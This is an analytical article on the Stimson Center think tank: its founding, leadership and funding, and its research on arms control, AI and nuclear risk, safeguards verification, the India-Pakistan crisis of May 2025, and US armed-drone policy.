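# The Stimson Center: work on military AI, nuclear stability and technology governance

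## How the Stimson Center began, how it is run and who pays for it

The Henry L. Stimson Center is a nonprofit, nonpartisan think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on international security and the institutions through which states cooperate. Arms control specialists Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon founded it in 1989 to look for practical ways to reduce nuclear danger. It has since grown to about twenty programs, on subjects ranging from North Korea's missile sites to dams on the Mekong. Artificial intelligence was a late addition and is spread across several programs. Researchers on nuclear risk, weapons, the United Nations and strategic foresight (the structured study of several plausible futures to test present policy) each began studying it as part of their own field.

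The center is named after Henry Stimson (1867–1950), a Republican lawyer who served presidents of both parties, twice as secretary of war and once as secretary of state. He oversaw the building of the atomic bomb and advised President Truman on its use against Japan. In September 1945, days before he retired, he urged Truman to approach the Soviet Union directly about controlling the bomb. He wrote that continuing to negotiate with it "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet distrust. Truman's government instead took the question to the United Nations, where the talks failed.

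Both founders had worked at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under President Carter, Blechman as an assistant director. Before that, at the Brookings Institution, Blechman had studied how the United States used its armed forces short of war. Krepon came to the agency from a congressional office and spent much of the 1980s at the Carnegie Endowment, working on how states can verify that others keep their treaties. In 1986 the two men published a study of nuclear risk reduction centers, an idea that Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner were promoting. Each capital would have a permanent office, and the two offices would exchange routine notices about missile launches and other military activity over a dedicated link. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open such offices, though the agreement did not remove any warheads.

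### Rules for rivals who will not disarm

In his work on arms control, Krepon started by accepting that nuclear-armed rivals believe their weapons keep them safe and are unlikely to change their minds soon. But deterrence works by threat, and the steps one side takes to make its threat credible can look to the other like preparations for an attack. A misread exercise, or a test launch mistaken for an attack, could then start a war that neither side wants. Rivals share an interest in preventing such a war, and they can act on it without trusting each other. Krepon therefore put much of his effort into confidence-building measures, which are modest steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of missile tests, that lower this risk without cutting arsenals. Governments that keep small promises for some years can also point to that record when someone proposes a larger one.

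One precedent he used was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed one another at close range and sometimes collided. The agreement set rules for how captains should maneuver and signal when their ships met, without reducing the size of either fleet. Under it, officers of the two navies also met every year to review violations.

From the early 1990s, Krepon took the approach to India and Pakistan, where it faced a problem that strategists call the stability-instability paradox. The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the idea in 1965. If two states can destroy each other, neither will start an all-out war. But each also knows that the other will hesitate to escalate a small fight, so starting one looks safer. Nuclear deterrence may therefore make smaller wars more likely.

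The Kargil war of 1999 is the usual example. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In February 1999 their prime ministers met in Lahore and promised to give each other notice of missile tests. That winter and spring, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied heights above the Indian town of Kargil. India fought to retake them and lost more than 500 soldiers, but its government forbade the air force to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure.

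Another political scientist, S. Paul Kapur, argued in 2005 that Kargil does not fit Snyder's logic. The paradox presupposes strategic stability, in which no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first or escalate in a crisis. Pakistan, the weaker side in conventional forces, gained its freedom of action from instability, because a real chance of escalation restrained India and drew in outside mediators. The disagreement matters for Krepon's program because a measure that makes nuclear escalation less likely could also make a limited attack more tempting if Snyder is right, but would remove some of the attacker's protection if Kapur is right. In a 2003 essay on the paradox in South Asia, Krepon emphasized misperception. He doubted that leaders in either country could control escalation as well as their plans assumed, and on that view hotlines and notices are useful under both theories.

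Krepon's proposed code of conduct for outer space is the clearest example of this method. Russia and China wanted a treaty banning weapons in orbit. Such a treaty has to define a space weapon, which is very hard because any satellite that can maneuver close to another can also ram it. Krepon proposed regulating behavior rather than objects. Under the model code that the Stimson Center published with partner organizations in 2007, states would not interfere harmfully with satellites, and would limit debris and give notice of risky maneuvers. The case for the code rested on states' self-interest. In January 2007 China had destroyed one of its own old satellites in a missile test, and the thousands of fragments threatened everyone's spacecraft, including China's.

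The European Union issued a similar draft code in 2008, and in 2012 the US government said it would join the effort. Negotiations collapsed in 2015, when Russia, China, India, Brazil and South Africa objected that the talks had no UN mandate. But in December 2022, 155 states voted in the UN General Assembly for a narrower measure, a resolution against destructive tests of antisatellite missiles. The resolution is not binding, and Russia and China opposed it.

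Such episodes are the best evidence for critics of confidence-building measures. They argue that states sign these agreements when relations are good enough that the agreements matter little, and ignore them when trust is lowest. Lahore is a painful example, because soldiers were moving when the promises were only weeks old.

Krepon replied partly that measures for avoiding conflict come before the more ambitious ones that build confidence or strengthen a peace, and that they require no trust. He argued the rest from the historical record, at length in *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* (2021), a history of arms control from 1945 on. The first US-Soviet hotline and the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests both followed within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in the same month that the United States mined the harbors of North Vietnam,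 a Soviet ally. Krepon credits the absence of nuclear war to deterrence combined with diplomacy, and thinks the major powers kept up deterrence after the Cold War but neglected diplomacy. He proposes defending a few norms, above all those against using and testing nuclear weapons, until 2045, the hundredth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima.

Events since then support a limited version of his case. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023 but said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, including in 2002, when their armies were mobilized against each other. In May 2025, after four days of air and missile strikes, their military operations chiefs arranged the ceasefire over a hotline. These examples don't answer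 the harder part of the objection. Kargil was a planned operation, and a hotline does little against an attacker who already understands the situation.

### The board and the presidency

Krepon led the Center until 2000 and died in July 2022. Blechman died in 2025. Brian Finlay took over as president from Ellen Laipson in October 2015, after she had run the Center for more than 13 years (Stimson Center, 2015). The Center quadrupled in size under him, according to its *Stimson Remembers the Life and Legacy of President and CEO Brian Finlay* (2026). He was still president when he died of cancer on June 3, 2026, aged 53.

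Rachel Stohl became acting president and chief executive. She had joined the Stimson Center in 2011, led its Conventional Defense program, which covers the arms trade and armed drones, and later oversaw all the center's research programs. In September 2026 she was still acting president, and the center had not named a permanent successor.

A volunteer board governs the Center and is responsible for its finances and integrity. Susan Chodakewitz, a member since 2018, has chaired the board since January 2024, according to the Stimson Center's *Susan Chodakewitz Appointed Chair of the Board of Directors*. She is also an executive vice president at the consultancy Cadmus, in charge of its public-sector growth strategy (Stimson Center, *Susan Chodakewitz*). In December 2025 the board added four members, including Brett Lambert, a former Pentagon official for industrial policy, and Eliot Kang, who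 ran nonproliferation policy at the State Department (Stimson Center, 2025). People with this background know how government makes decisions, but some also work for firms that sell to it, which is one reason outsiders ask about conflicts of interest.

The Stimson Center has a small staff for the range of subjects it covers. *Our Core Values* reports 76 employees, 24 board members and 66 outside affiliates in December 2025. Of the employees, 34 are directors or deputy directors of policy programs, and 29 are research staff below them. This suggests many small teams, which helps explain why work on AI began in several parts of the Center at once.

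### Where the money comes from

The Center took in $14.9 million in 2024 and spent $13.7 million, nearly two-thirds of it on salaries and benefits, according to Impala's *The Henry L Stimson Center*, a profile drawn from financial filings. The Center had barely broken even in 2023, based on figures in InfluenceWatch's *Henry L. Stimson Center*.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $6,861,819 | $6,292,000 |
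| Government grants | $2,282,126 | $5,297,970 |
| Fees for services | $3,752,363 | $3,124,814 |
| Total revenue | $12,996,168 | $14,861,548 |
| Total spending | $12,975,509 | $13,743,006 |

Government grants more than doubled in a year, but the increase may be weak evidence of a trend. The Center books a multi-year commitment in the year the donor makes it, according to the Stimson Center's *Funding & Finances*, so one large award can distort that year's funding mix. US tax rules also put grants from foreign governments on the same line as US grants. The Center spent only $1.51 million of US federal awards in 2024, according to the audit record in ProcurementExpress' *Audit 366884*. The remaining $3.8 million or so in government grants must be foreign money, US awards not yet spent, or both. The auditor reported no findings against the Center.

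The MacArthur Foundation stands out among the Center's private foundation donors, having given it $15.7 million between 1990 and 2023, according to the foundation's *Grant Search*. That includes $1.9 million in 2021 for nuclear work. MacArthur decided that year to leave the nuclear field, a serious loss for the field, but it still funds Stimson. The foundation's *Stimson Center* lists a further $500,000 over two years from 2025. The Carnegie Corporation of New York also gave in 2025. Across the 30 grants that Impala counts, the median is $105,000 and the largest is $500,000.

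Most foundation money is for a specific subject. Grants in the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *The Henry L. Stimson Center* include $150,000 for a dialogue on the Middle East and $85,000 for research by the China and Conventional Defense programs. The Stimson Center's *2022 Donors and Funders* (2024) lists a program and an amount beside each name, with gifts from individuals shown in ranges. It includes amounts as small as the American Bar Association's $2,500 for Conventional Defense.

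Microsoft has partnered with the Center over several years on the Responsible AI Fellowship, which brings in people from what the Center calls the global majority, roughly the countries outside the rich West. Microsoft sells AI and has a stake in how governments regulate it.

### Independence and its critics

The Center says in its policy that it has a duty to keep its work ["free from conflict or bias"](Stimson Center) and that public transparency is one way to do so.

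The Stimson Center tells prospective donors that it publishes a list of its funders every year and makes its ethics, integrity and independence policies available for review. Transparify, which rated think tanks on how openly they name their funders, gave it the top mark of five stars in 2015.

Public criticism of such funding peaked in 2014, when *The New York Times* reported that foreign governments were buying influence at Washington think tanks. Stimson's reply, *A message from Stimson Center President and CEO Ellen Laipson*, said that its staff reviewed every funding arrangement to protect scholars' independence, and that global problems call for work with governments as well as private groups. The president of Brookings similarly argued in *The New Republic*'s *Brookings President* that a think tank may accept a government's money as long as the donor has no say over the conclusions.

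The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a more restrained US foreign policy, says that outright pay-for-research deals are rare but that donors often attach conditions to their money, which leads to censorship and a filtering of perspectives. In nuclear policy, Stimson's original subject, researchers surveyed the funding of 45 leading think tanks and found that practically all took money from nuclear weapons contractors or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. Their interviews indicated real effects on intellectual freedom. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) does not list Stimson among the three largest recipients of Pentagon contractor money for 2024. The Atlantic Council received the most, $2.53 million.

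Laipson's answer works well against the charge that donors dictate conclusions, but less well against the subtler charge that funding limits which projects get proposed. A review of contracts can reveal a donor's demand for a particular conclusion, but neither a review nor even a detailed donor list can show which projects nobody proposed because no funder would have paid for them.

### Where to find the work on AI

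The Stimson Center's *Staff & Affiliates* lists AI alongside conventional arms and nonproliferation under Trade & Technology, one of the Center's five research areas, but the work is spread across several programs. An initiative called Nuclear Disruption covers AI and nuclear risk. The Conventional Defense program, which housed an earlier task force on US drone policy, covers armed drones. The Center's global governance researchers write proposals for the United Nations, some of them in reports with the Doha Forum, a conference that Qatar's foreign ministry organizes. The site menu in *Trends in Global Arms Trade Transparency* also lists a Strategic Foresight Hub, a Cyber Program and the Global Governance Innovation Network, which links the Center with outside institutions working on UN reform.

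## AI and the risk of nuclear war

Three parts of the Stimson Center study how AI affects nuclear danger. Cindy Vestergaard leads one of them, the Converging Technologies and Global Security program. "Converging technologies" is Stimson's term for AI, quantum technology, 3D printing and synthetic biology advancing together and strengthening one another. Much of the program's work concerns safeguards, the inspections and records the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Stimson Center's *Converging Technology and Global Security* describes the program's projects, which test distributed ledgers (shared records that are very hard to alter unnoticed) for use in safeguards, nuclear security and trade in materials with both civilian and military uses.

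Elizabeth Threlkeld's South Asia program studies the rivalry between India and Pakistan and publishes the online magazine *South Asian Voices*. Recent work in Stimson's *India-Pakistan* covers air defense, Pakistan's strategy and China's role in the region.

The Stimson Center's Nuclear Disruption initiative brings together these and other programs. It lists ten experts, including Vestergaard and Threlkeld, and its themes range from regional crises to reactor design. It commissions research, holds events and helps states improve their nuclear rules. The researchers who write most about AI work mainly on inspections, while those who study real crises have so far had little to report about AI.

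### Four ways AI could unsettle deterrence

Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. In *A Critical Juncture*, Vestergaard (2025) warns that opaque AI in nuclear weapons systems could lower the threshold for decisions, make miscalculation more likely and encourage escalation. A Stimson Center commentary for the eightieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima raises the same worry about "black box" models, whose influence on a decision is hard to trace.

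Suppose an AI model combines radar and satellite data and gives officers a 90 percent probability of an attack. This is dangerous if the estimate is wrong and officers act on it without being able to see how the model reached it. Errors are likely because there is no record of a real nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train the model on simulations. Whether officers would defer to it depends on what else they know. In September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that five American missiles were in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. An officer who receives all information through one model may have no reason for doubt that is independent of the model.

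Stimson has written less about the risk that AI will leave leaders less time to decide. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, with or without AI, so software that processes sensor data faster should leave a leader more of those minutes to think. AI shortens the time to decide only if the other side uses it to plan and launch strikes faster, or if leaders fear that it will and adopt plans to fire before they have confirmed an attack.

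Forged evidence is another concern in the Hiroshima commentary. Language models and deepfakes make false text, sound and video easy to produce, and can turn online rumor into mass disinformation. To affect a nuclear crisis, a forgery would have to reach leaders, or a public pressing them to act, before anyone could check it, and it would have to concern something the government could not verify with its own sensors. A fake video of a missile launch should not persuade a government with early-warning satellites, but India and Pakistan have much less early-warning equipment than the United States and Russia. Satellites also cannot disprove a fake recording of a general giving an order.

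The commentary's boldest claim is that quantum sensors will erode second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with forces that survive an enemy's first attack. Deterrence depends on this capability, so states protect those forces by putting them on mobile launchers or in submarines, which are hard to find. Quantum sensors can measure tiny changes in gravity and magnetic fields and, according to the commentary, will locate these forces faster and more precisely. AI would matter because it can pick a faint signal out of noise.

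But an attacker has to find almost all the launchers at once and hit them before they move. If it has a 90 percent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 12 percent chance of destroying all of them. At 99 percent per launcher, the figure rises to 82 percent, which leaves nearly a one-in-five risk of retaliation. The chances may not be independent, since a sensor that can find one submarine may be able to find every submarine of that type. The commentary cites no sensor that has tracked a submarine at a useful range. Still, a state that believes its forces are exposed might prepare to fire early, even before such sensors work.

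### "Verify then trust"

Canada's foreign ministry commissioned the memo *A Critical Juncture* for a June 2025 workshop at Wilton Park, a British government conference center. Canada was then chairing the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, which began at the 2002 Kananaskis summit and has 31 members, according to the Global Partnership's *A Message from Canada as Incoming GP President for 2025*. The partnership funds practical projects against nuclear, chemical and biological threats. The memo carries Vestergaard's byline, while the Stimson Center's *AI Security* also credits Richard Cupitt and others.

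In US-Soviet arms control, "trust but verify" meant that each side accepted the other's promises and then checked them. Checking only works if the evidence is genuine. Vestergaard argues that this is less safe to assume with AI, which people can use to fake test results and certificates for nuclear parts, falsify safeguards data or corrupt a monitoring system's training data. She expects a shift to "verify then trust", in which inspectors establish that data and equipment are reliable before drawing conclusions about compliance.

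The proposal would change less for the IAEA than the slogan suggests. According to the Hiroshima commentary, inspectors already follow the rule "never trust, just verify", and the agency's newer cameras already sign their images electronically. The proposal could help more where checks on data are weaker, such as in customs declarations or supply chains for reactor parts.

Vestergaard asks governments in the Global Partnership to state their priorities for technologies relevant to weapons of mass destruction, fund research on countermeasures and give companies reasons to take part. The partnership would lead the development of technical tools against proliferation by linking existing groups of companies, officials and researchers in a "consortia of consortia." She also wants international organizations to update the weapons conventions and agree on a shared vocabulary. Universities would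 assess what is needed, since their work can avoid the secrecy rules that bind governments. The memo includes no budget, deadline or first project, so a government could accept all its proposals without changing much.

### An anomaly in a storage hall

The memo gives more detail about ledgers, which could record who handled a piece of data, such as surveillance video, and when. For example, an IAEA camera might photograph a hall of spent reactor fuel every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year. AI software trained to recognize what the hall normally looks like could flag a picture from 2:10 a.m. in which a transport cask is out of place. This step is realistic because, according to the Stimson Center commentary, the IAEA increasingly uses AI to analyze surveillance data.

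Before interpreting the picture, the inspector checks its history. When the camera took the picture, it computed a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and entered the hash and the time in the ledger. The facility's server, the agency's network and the AI software each added an entry when they handled the file. Every entry contains the hash of the previous one, and several parties hold copies of the ledger, so others can tell if anyone rewrites an old entry.

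The inspector computes the hash again. If it differs from the first entry, something altered or damaged the picture, and the later entries help locate the step where this happened. If it matches, the inspector compares the picture with the movements the operator declared. A repair record may explain the cask. If there is no explanation, the inspector can examine the seals, question the operator or ask for a visit. The software only selected the picture for review, and people still judge the state's conduct.

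A matching hash proves that nobody changed the file after the camera registered it, but not that the scene was real, since someone could have put a photograph in front of the lens. If the AI wrongly flags one picture in a thousand, this camera alone produces about 105 false alarms a year, and a tired inspector may start to dismiss them. If its developers make it less sensitive, it will miss more real events, so inspectors would still need to look at a random sample of the pictures it did not flag.

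Vestergaard's work on ledgers predates the current interest in AI. She directed the Center's safeguards program from 2016 to 2022 and the Blockchain in Practice program from 2018 to 2022, according to the Stimson Center's *Cindy Vestergaard*. In 2020 the Center, Finland's nuclear regulator and the University of New South Wales presented SLAFKA, a prototype ledger for nuclear material records. Her January 2026 policy memo, *Harnessing AI to Move from Threat to Threat Reduction*, shifts the focus from the dangers of AI to its use in reducing danger, as its title indicates.

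### Testing the memo

*A Critical Juncture* underestimated the pace of AI. It said that agentic AI, meaning autonomous systems that set and pursue goals, "may be a decade away," though it noted that agents for specific tasks were already doing complex work. In July 2025, the month the Global Partnership published the memo in its newsletter, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out multi-step tasks for users.

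A defender of the memo could answer that such an agent pursues goals that people give it, but the harms Vestergaard expected don't require a machine to choose its own goals. She expected agents to speed up weapons development, hide responsibility for attacks and strain safeguards. Those harms require a machine that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and such machines now exist. The mistake makes her warning more urgent, but any plan that relied on ten years of preparation needs a new timetable.

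Some of the numbers are also weak. The memo says that less than 3 percent of AI research focuses on safety, citing an explanatory page on the website of IBM, which sells AI. It doesn't explain which papers were counted or what qualified as safety research. The Hiroshima commentary repeats the figure without a source. Several of the memo's fraud statistics come from Entrust, which sells identity checks. They describe attempts to pass such checks, so they are poor evidence about forgery in a nuclear crisis.

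The memo's most alarming example is an experiment in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model, and it identified 40,000 toxic molecules, including nerve agents, in under six hours. The experiment produced only a list, so an attacker would still have to obtain ingredients, make the substance and deliver it. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a January 2026 paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Bajema and Zarka distinguish the capability to build weapons of mass destruction from the intent to do so. They conclude that AI has not yet revolutionized the spread of these weapons, though the threat needs careful attention.

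Vestergaard also has past ties to both the client and the technology. She advised on the Global Partnership at Canada's foreign ministry, and in 2023 she was a vice president at DataTrails, a company that sells tools for tracking where data came from. Her Stimson biography discloses both jobs. They are a reason to want trials by people with no stake in the result, though they do not make the case for ledgers wrong.

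By the end of 2025 the partnership had launched a strategy and action plan on technologies relevant to weapons of mass destruction, according to the Canadian presidency's outgoing message (Global Partnership, 2025). This fits what Vestergaard recommended, but it is weak evidence of her influence, because Canada had chosen the subject before it commissioned the memo and the message does not mention Stimson. The message lists AI, 3D printing, drones and gene editing, but not quantum technology, which has a full section in the memo.

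The phrase "verify then trust" appears in Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025), the report of the workshop, but the rapporteur was Christina McAllister, a director at Stimson, so this is weak evidence of influence outside Stimson. The report has better evidence for the ledger work. It lists MATCH, a Stimson project that uses a ledger to simplify declarations of trade in dual-use chemicals, among the projects in which partnership governments have invested. It also reports that the IAEA has held workshops on ledgers and AI for safeguards, which shows interest but not adoption.

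### Four days in May 2025

The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs that year's crisis between India and Pakistan. Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany and a nonresident fellow in the center's South Asia program, wrote it within three weeks of the crisis. On April 22, gunmen killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck nine sites there on May 7. By May 10, the two countries had fought with artillery, missiles and drones, and fewer than 200 people appear to have died.

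Smugglers and others had used drones along the border before, but this was the first time India and Pakistan both used them to damage each other. On the night of May 7, Pakistan appears to have sent waves of drones toward India, many of them cheap models that may have served to clutter radar screens and probe air defenses. India attacked Pakistani air defenses the next morning and said it was responding in the same domain and with the same intensity.

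Pakistan publicly denied sending any drones, so India's reply, which reached Pakistan's two largest cities, Karachi and Lahore, looked to many Pakistanis like a new attack. Drones made this confusion more likely because a government can deny sending one more easily than it can deny a raid by crewed aircraft. Drones also limited the violence in some ways. No crewed aircraft appears to have entered the other side's airspace, and even the largest Pakistani drone that Clary could identify carried a warhead perhaps a tenth the size of those on India's cruise missiles.

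Before dawn on May 10, India struck at least eleven sites, including Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, a little over a kilometer from the offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear operations. A few hours later, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees nuclear use. The defense minister then denied that any meeting was scheduled. Clary finds less open nuclear signaling than in many earlier crises. He describes India as "several doors away from the nuclear one," but cannot tell whether Pakistan understood the strike that way. He told Reuters that the strike may have looked more dangerous than India intended.

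False reports spread widely, and old footage and official claims were enough to cause confusion. Pakistan's military spokesman claimed that Indian missiles had landed on the Indian city of Amritsar, but Clary found no evidence of this. Social media users claimed that India had hit a nuclear storage site at Kirana Hills, and at least one video they shared came from another conflict years earlier.

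In Clary's account, AI played no role in the escalation. He describes drones, long-range missiles, false claims, and Indian and Pakistani governments that sometimes misread each other's restraint. The fear is that AI will make each of these worse, by producing better forgeries or helping one side find the other's launchers. The May 2025 crisis makes this fear plausible, because the misreading happened without AI. But it also counts against the most alarming version, because both governments chose to stop even though neither could easily tell whose turn it was to strike. They agreed the ceasefire over the military hotline, but India did not answer Pakistan's first call that morning, and American officials had already been passing messages between the two.

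Writers in the program put more weight on politics than on software. South Asian Voices (2025) describes the crisis as a sign that India is more willing to use conventional force below the nuclear threshold, and connects this with Krepon's work on the stability-instability paradox. Pervaiz's *One Year After Pahalgam* (2026) considers how the two countries' rival accounts of the crisis could shape the next one. If each believes it won by escalating, both may start the next crisis at a higher level of force. Threlkeld's *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) treats the fighting as a major expansion of conventional conflict between nuclear powers. Clary also expects later crises to be more severe, and thinks new weapons could make the next one look quite different.

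### The case that AI could steady nuclear decisions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI could also reduce nuclear risk. They were writing for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, not for Stimson. AI could improve early warning, which would mean fewer false alarms and surprises. It could also help a state's retaliatory forces survive an attack, and leaders who are sure of those forces have less reason to fire in haste. Scharre and Depp returned to the question in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), as militaries used AI in more of their work.

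Others favor narrower uses. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin sees benefits in using AI for maintenance and operational planning, but argues that some risks are inherent in machine learning and that people must keep meaningful control of nuclear decisions. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* recommends language models for studying how a conflict might escalate. It opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions, because the risks to stability probably outweigh the benefits.

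These benefits depend on who has the technology and whether it works. A sensor that helps one country detect an attack may also help it find another country's submarines. An early-warning model reduces false alarms only if it performs well in a real crisis, for which nobody has test data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) argues that states are already adding AI to nuclear systems without adequate safety frameworks. It calls on every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for ways AI could cause them to fail.

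Almost everyone in this debate wants a human to make the final decision. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons (Ford 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*). But a president can control the decision and still depend on AI for the warning, the estimate of what the enemy intends and the list of options. Vestergaard observes in a memo that regulators have said little about where in a chain of decisions human intervention matters most. For early warning, one answer would be to require a second source of information that does not pass through the same model, which would preserve the kind of independent doubt that Petrov had.

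Such a rule would be a confidence-building measure of the sort Krepon favored. Larger agreements look unlikely. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than those on other nuclear or AI questions. Perry World House researchers have begun looking for agreements that both Beijing and Washington might accept.

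## Armed drones, autonomous weapons and military rivalry with China

The Stimson Center's work on military AI grew out of its research on remotely piloted armed drones. In 2013 the Center set up a ten-member task force on US drone policy. Rachel Stohl, now the Center's acting president, directed the project. The task force's chairs were John Abizaid, a retired general who had commanded US forces in the Middle East, and Rosa Brooks, a Georgetown law professor who had advised the Pentagon. The other members included a former deputy director of the CIA's counterterrorism center, a former CIA general counsel, a former State Department legal adviser, and Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot. All ten had worked in the executive branch. This experience gave their doubts about drone strikes some weight in Washington, and may also explain why they trusted the good faith of the officials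 who ordered the strikes.

### Low-risk strikes and long wars

The Stimson Center's *Recommendations and Report of the Task Force on US Drone Policy* (2014) first rejected several common criticisms of drones. Fewer than 1 percent of the Pentagon's 8,000 or so drones carried weapons at any given time. A drone can watch a target for days before it fires, so the task force thought it killed fewer civilians than crewed aircraft would. The task force also doubted that remote killing feels like a video game, since an operator may watch a man's daily routine for weeks and then see him die on screen.

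Their claim about civilians was hard to check. US strikes had killed an estimated 2,000 to 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London estimated that between 416 and 951 of the dead were civilians. US officials disputed such figures but published none of their own.

The task force's members worried more about the targeted killings that drones made possible. The political scientist Sarah Kreps had estimated that the United States had used drones for about 98 percent of its roughly 465 targeted killings away from battlefields since 2002. The task force reasoned that without drones the United States would have attempted far fewer, because a ground raid would have put American soldiers at risk and a crewed aircraft would probably have killed more civilians.

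From this they argued that low-risk strikes could lead to continual or wider war. A president who risks no pilot can approve strikes on targets that would not have justified risking one. Each strike may remove a militant but leaves the local political conflict that produced him. If attacks continue, the campaign looks like a failure and pressure for more strikes grows. Brooks told NPR that killing people one by one can make matters worse because the roots of the problem are political. An enemy may also shoot at a drone more readily than at a crewed plane, which could start a cycle of retaliation.

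Other governments could copy the American legal argument too. The members imagined Russia killing opponents of its annexation of Crimea, calling them terrorists and refusing, as US officials did, to reveal its evidence.

Later events support part of the argument. The Stimson Center's *An Action Plan on U.S. Drone Policy* (2018) counts 49 strikes outside war zones under President Bush, more than 550 under President Obama and at least 80 in President Trump's first year. In September 2025 the US military began attacking boats it said were carrying drugs, on the theory that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels. The attacks had killed more than 100 people by the end of that year.

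But drone campaigns can also end, as US strikes in Pakistan did in 2018 after peaking in 2010. Losing a drone can even make restraint easier. When Iran shot down a US drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

### Secrecy and oversight

The task force wanted the government to acknowledge strikes after the fact, publish the number of people killed and explain the legal basis. It also wanted the military to take over nearly all strikes from the CIA, whose targeting procedures were secret. It called for an independent commission with access to classified files to review past strikes, and for a separate government study of whether the strikes did more good than harm.

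In February 2016 Stohl graded the Obama administration on twelve goals drawn from the recommendations. No grade was higher than a C, according to the Stimson Center's *Obama Administration Receives Poor Grades On Reforming U.S. Drone Policy* (2016). The administration received Fs for publishing data, strengthening oversight and explaining the law. Stohl also listed six steps the administration could take quickly.

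The Obama administration took versions of several of these steps within the year. In July 2016 Obama ordered officials to publish annual counts of strikes and deaths outside war zones, investigate reports of civilian casualties, consider evidence from outside organizations and offer condolence payments. The administration also released a redacted version of its 2013 rules for such strikes, which required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. In December it published a report on the legal basis for using force.

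The Stimson Center says that its attention to the subject led to more transparency. This is plausible for the July order, which matches several items on the Center's list. But Obama had already promised more openness in a May 2013 speech, and the Center created the task force partly in response. The release of the rules is easier to explain, because the American Civil Liberties Union had sued for them. The administration already wanted to disclose more, and Stimson probably helped it decide what to disclose.

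In March 2019 Trump revoked the section of the order that required the annual public count, though he left the provisions on investigations and condolence payments in place. By then Congress required the Pentagon to report civilian casualties every year, but the Stimson Center had already pointed out that the CIA had no matching requirement.

Proposals that would have limited officials' freedom of action fared worse. No president created the commission. In 2017 the CIA reportedly sought more authority to carry out strikes, and the White House reportedly dropped the rule that a target must pose an imminent threat. It also gave commanders more say, while apparently keeping the requirement of near-certainty that civilians would not be harmed. In its 2018 plan, Stimson was still calling for the study of costs and benefits it had proposed in 2014.

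The plan also raised the newer problem of the United States giving drone video to foreign forces so that they could attack suspects themselves. Stimson found no clear public rules on which partners could receive the video or how they decided whom to kill. A government could therefore reduce its own strike count while helping others carry out strikes.

Critics said the task force accepted too much. Its members disagreed with those who called targeted killing illegal, though they also found the practice hard to reconcile with the rule of law. Calhoun, in *EPIC FAIL*, argues that the UN Charter and the Geneva Conventions already set the rules and that the United States had abandoned them. On that view, calling for new norms treats violations of existing law as gaps in it. The Libertarian Institute's *US Drone Policy Goes from Bad to Worse* (2018) dismisses the whole effort, claiming that nobody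 in government reads the reports. That claim is hard to believe given the July 2016 order, though what later happened to the order makes it more understandable.

Supporters of the strikes had the opposite worry, that more rules would restrict the United States too much. A commander who has to wait for several agencies may lose a target who moves. This is a fair objection to one of Stimson's 2018 recommendations, to restore the full interagency review of each proposed target. It applies less to the 2014 proposals, which allowed secrecy before and during a strike and gave the commission no role in approving strikes.

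### Selling drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement created in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Its 35 member states apply a strong presumption against exporting any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. This rule covers large armed drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper.

The task force thought the rule might push buyers toward other suppliers, but it still wanted the government to keep the presumption, say clearly when it would make an exception, and severely restrict armed drones. It also wanted officials to consider dangers that a test based on range and weight would miss, such as a swarm of small drones.

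Obama's 2015 export policy required buyers to accept four principles of proper use. In October 2016, 53 states signed a joint declaration on the export and use of armed drones, and a core group of six, including the United States, Britain and Japan, began drafting standards. The group had not finished by June 2018 and appears never to have agreed on a text. China, a major exporter, stayed out. The declaration was narrower than the task force's main request, for norms on when a state may kill people outside a battlefield.

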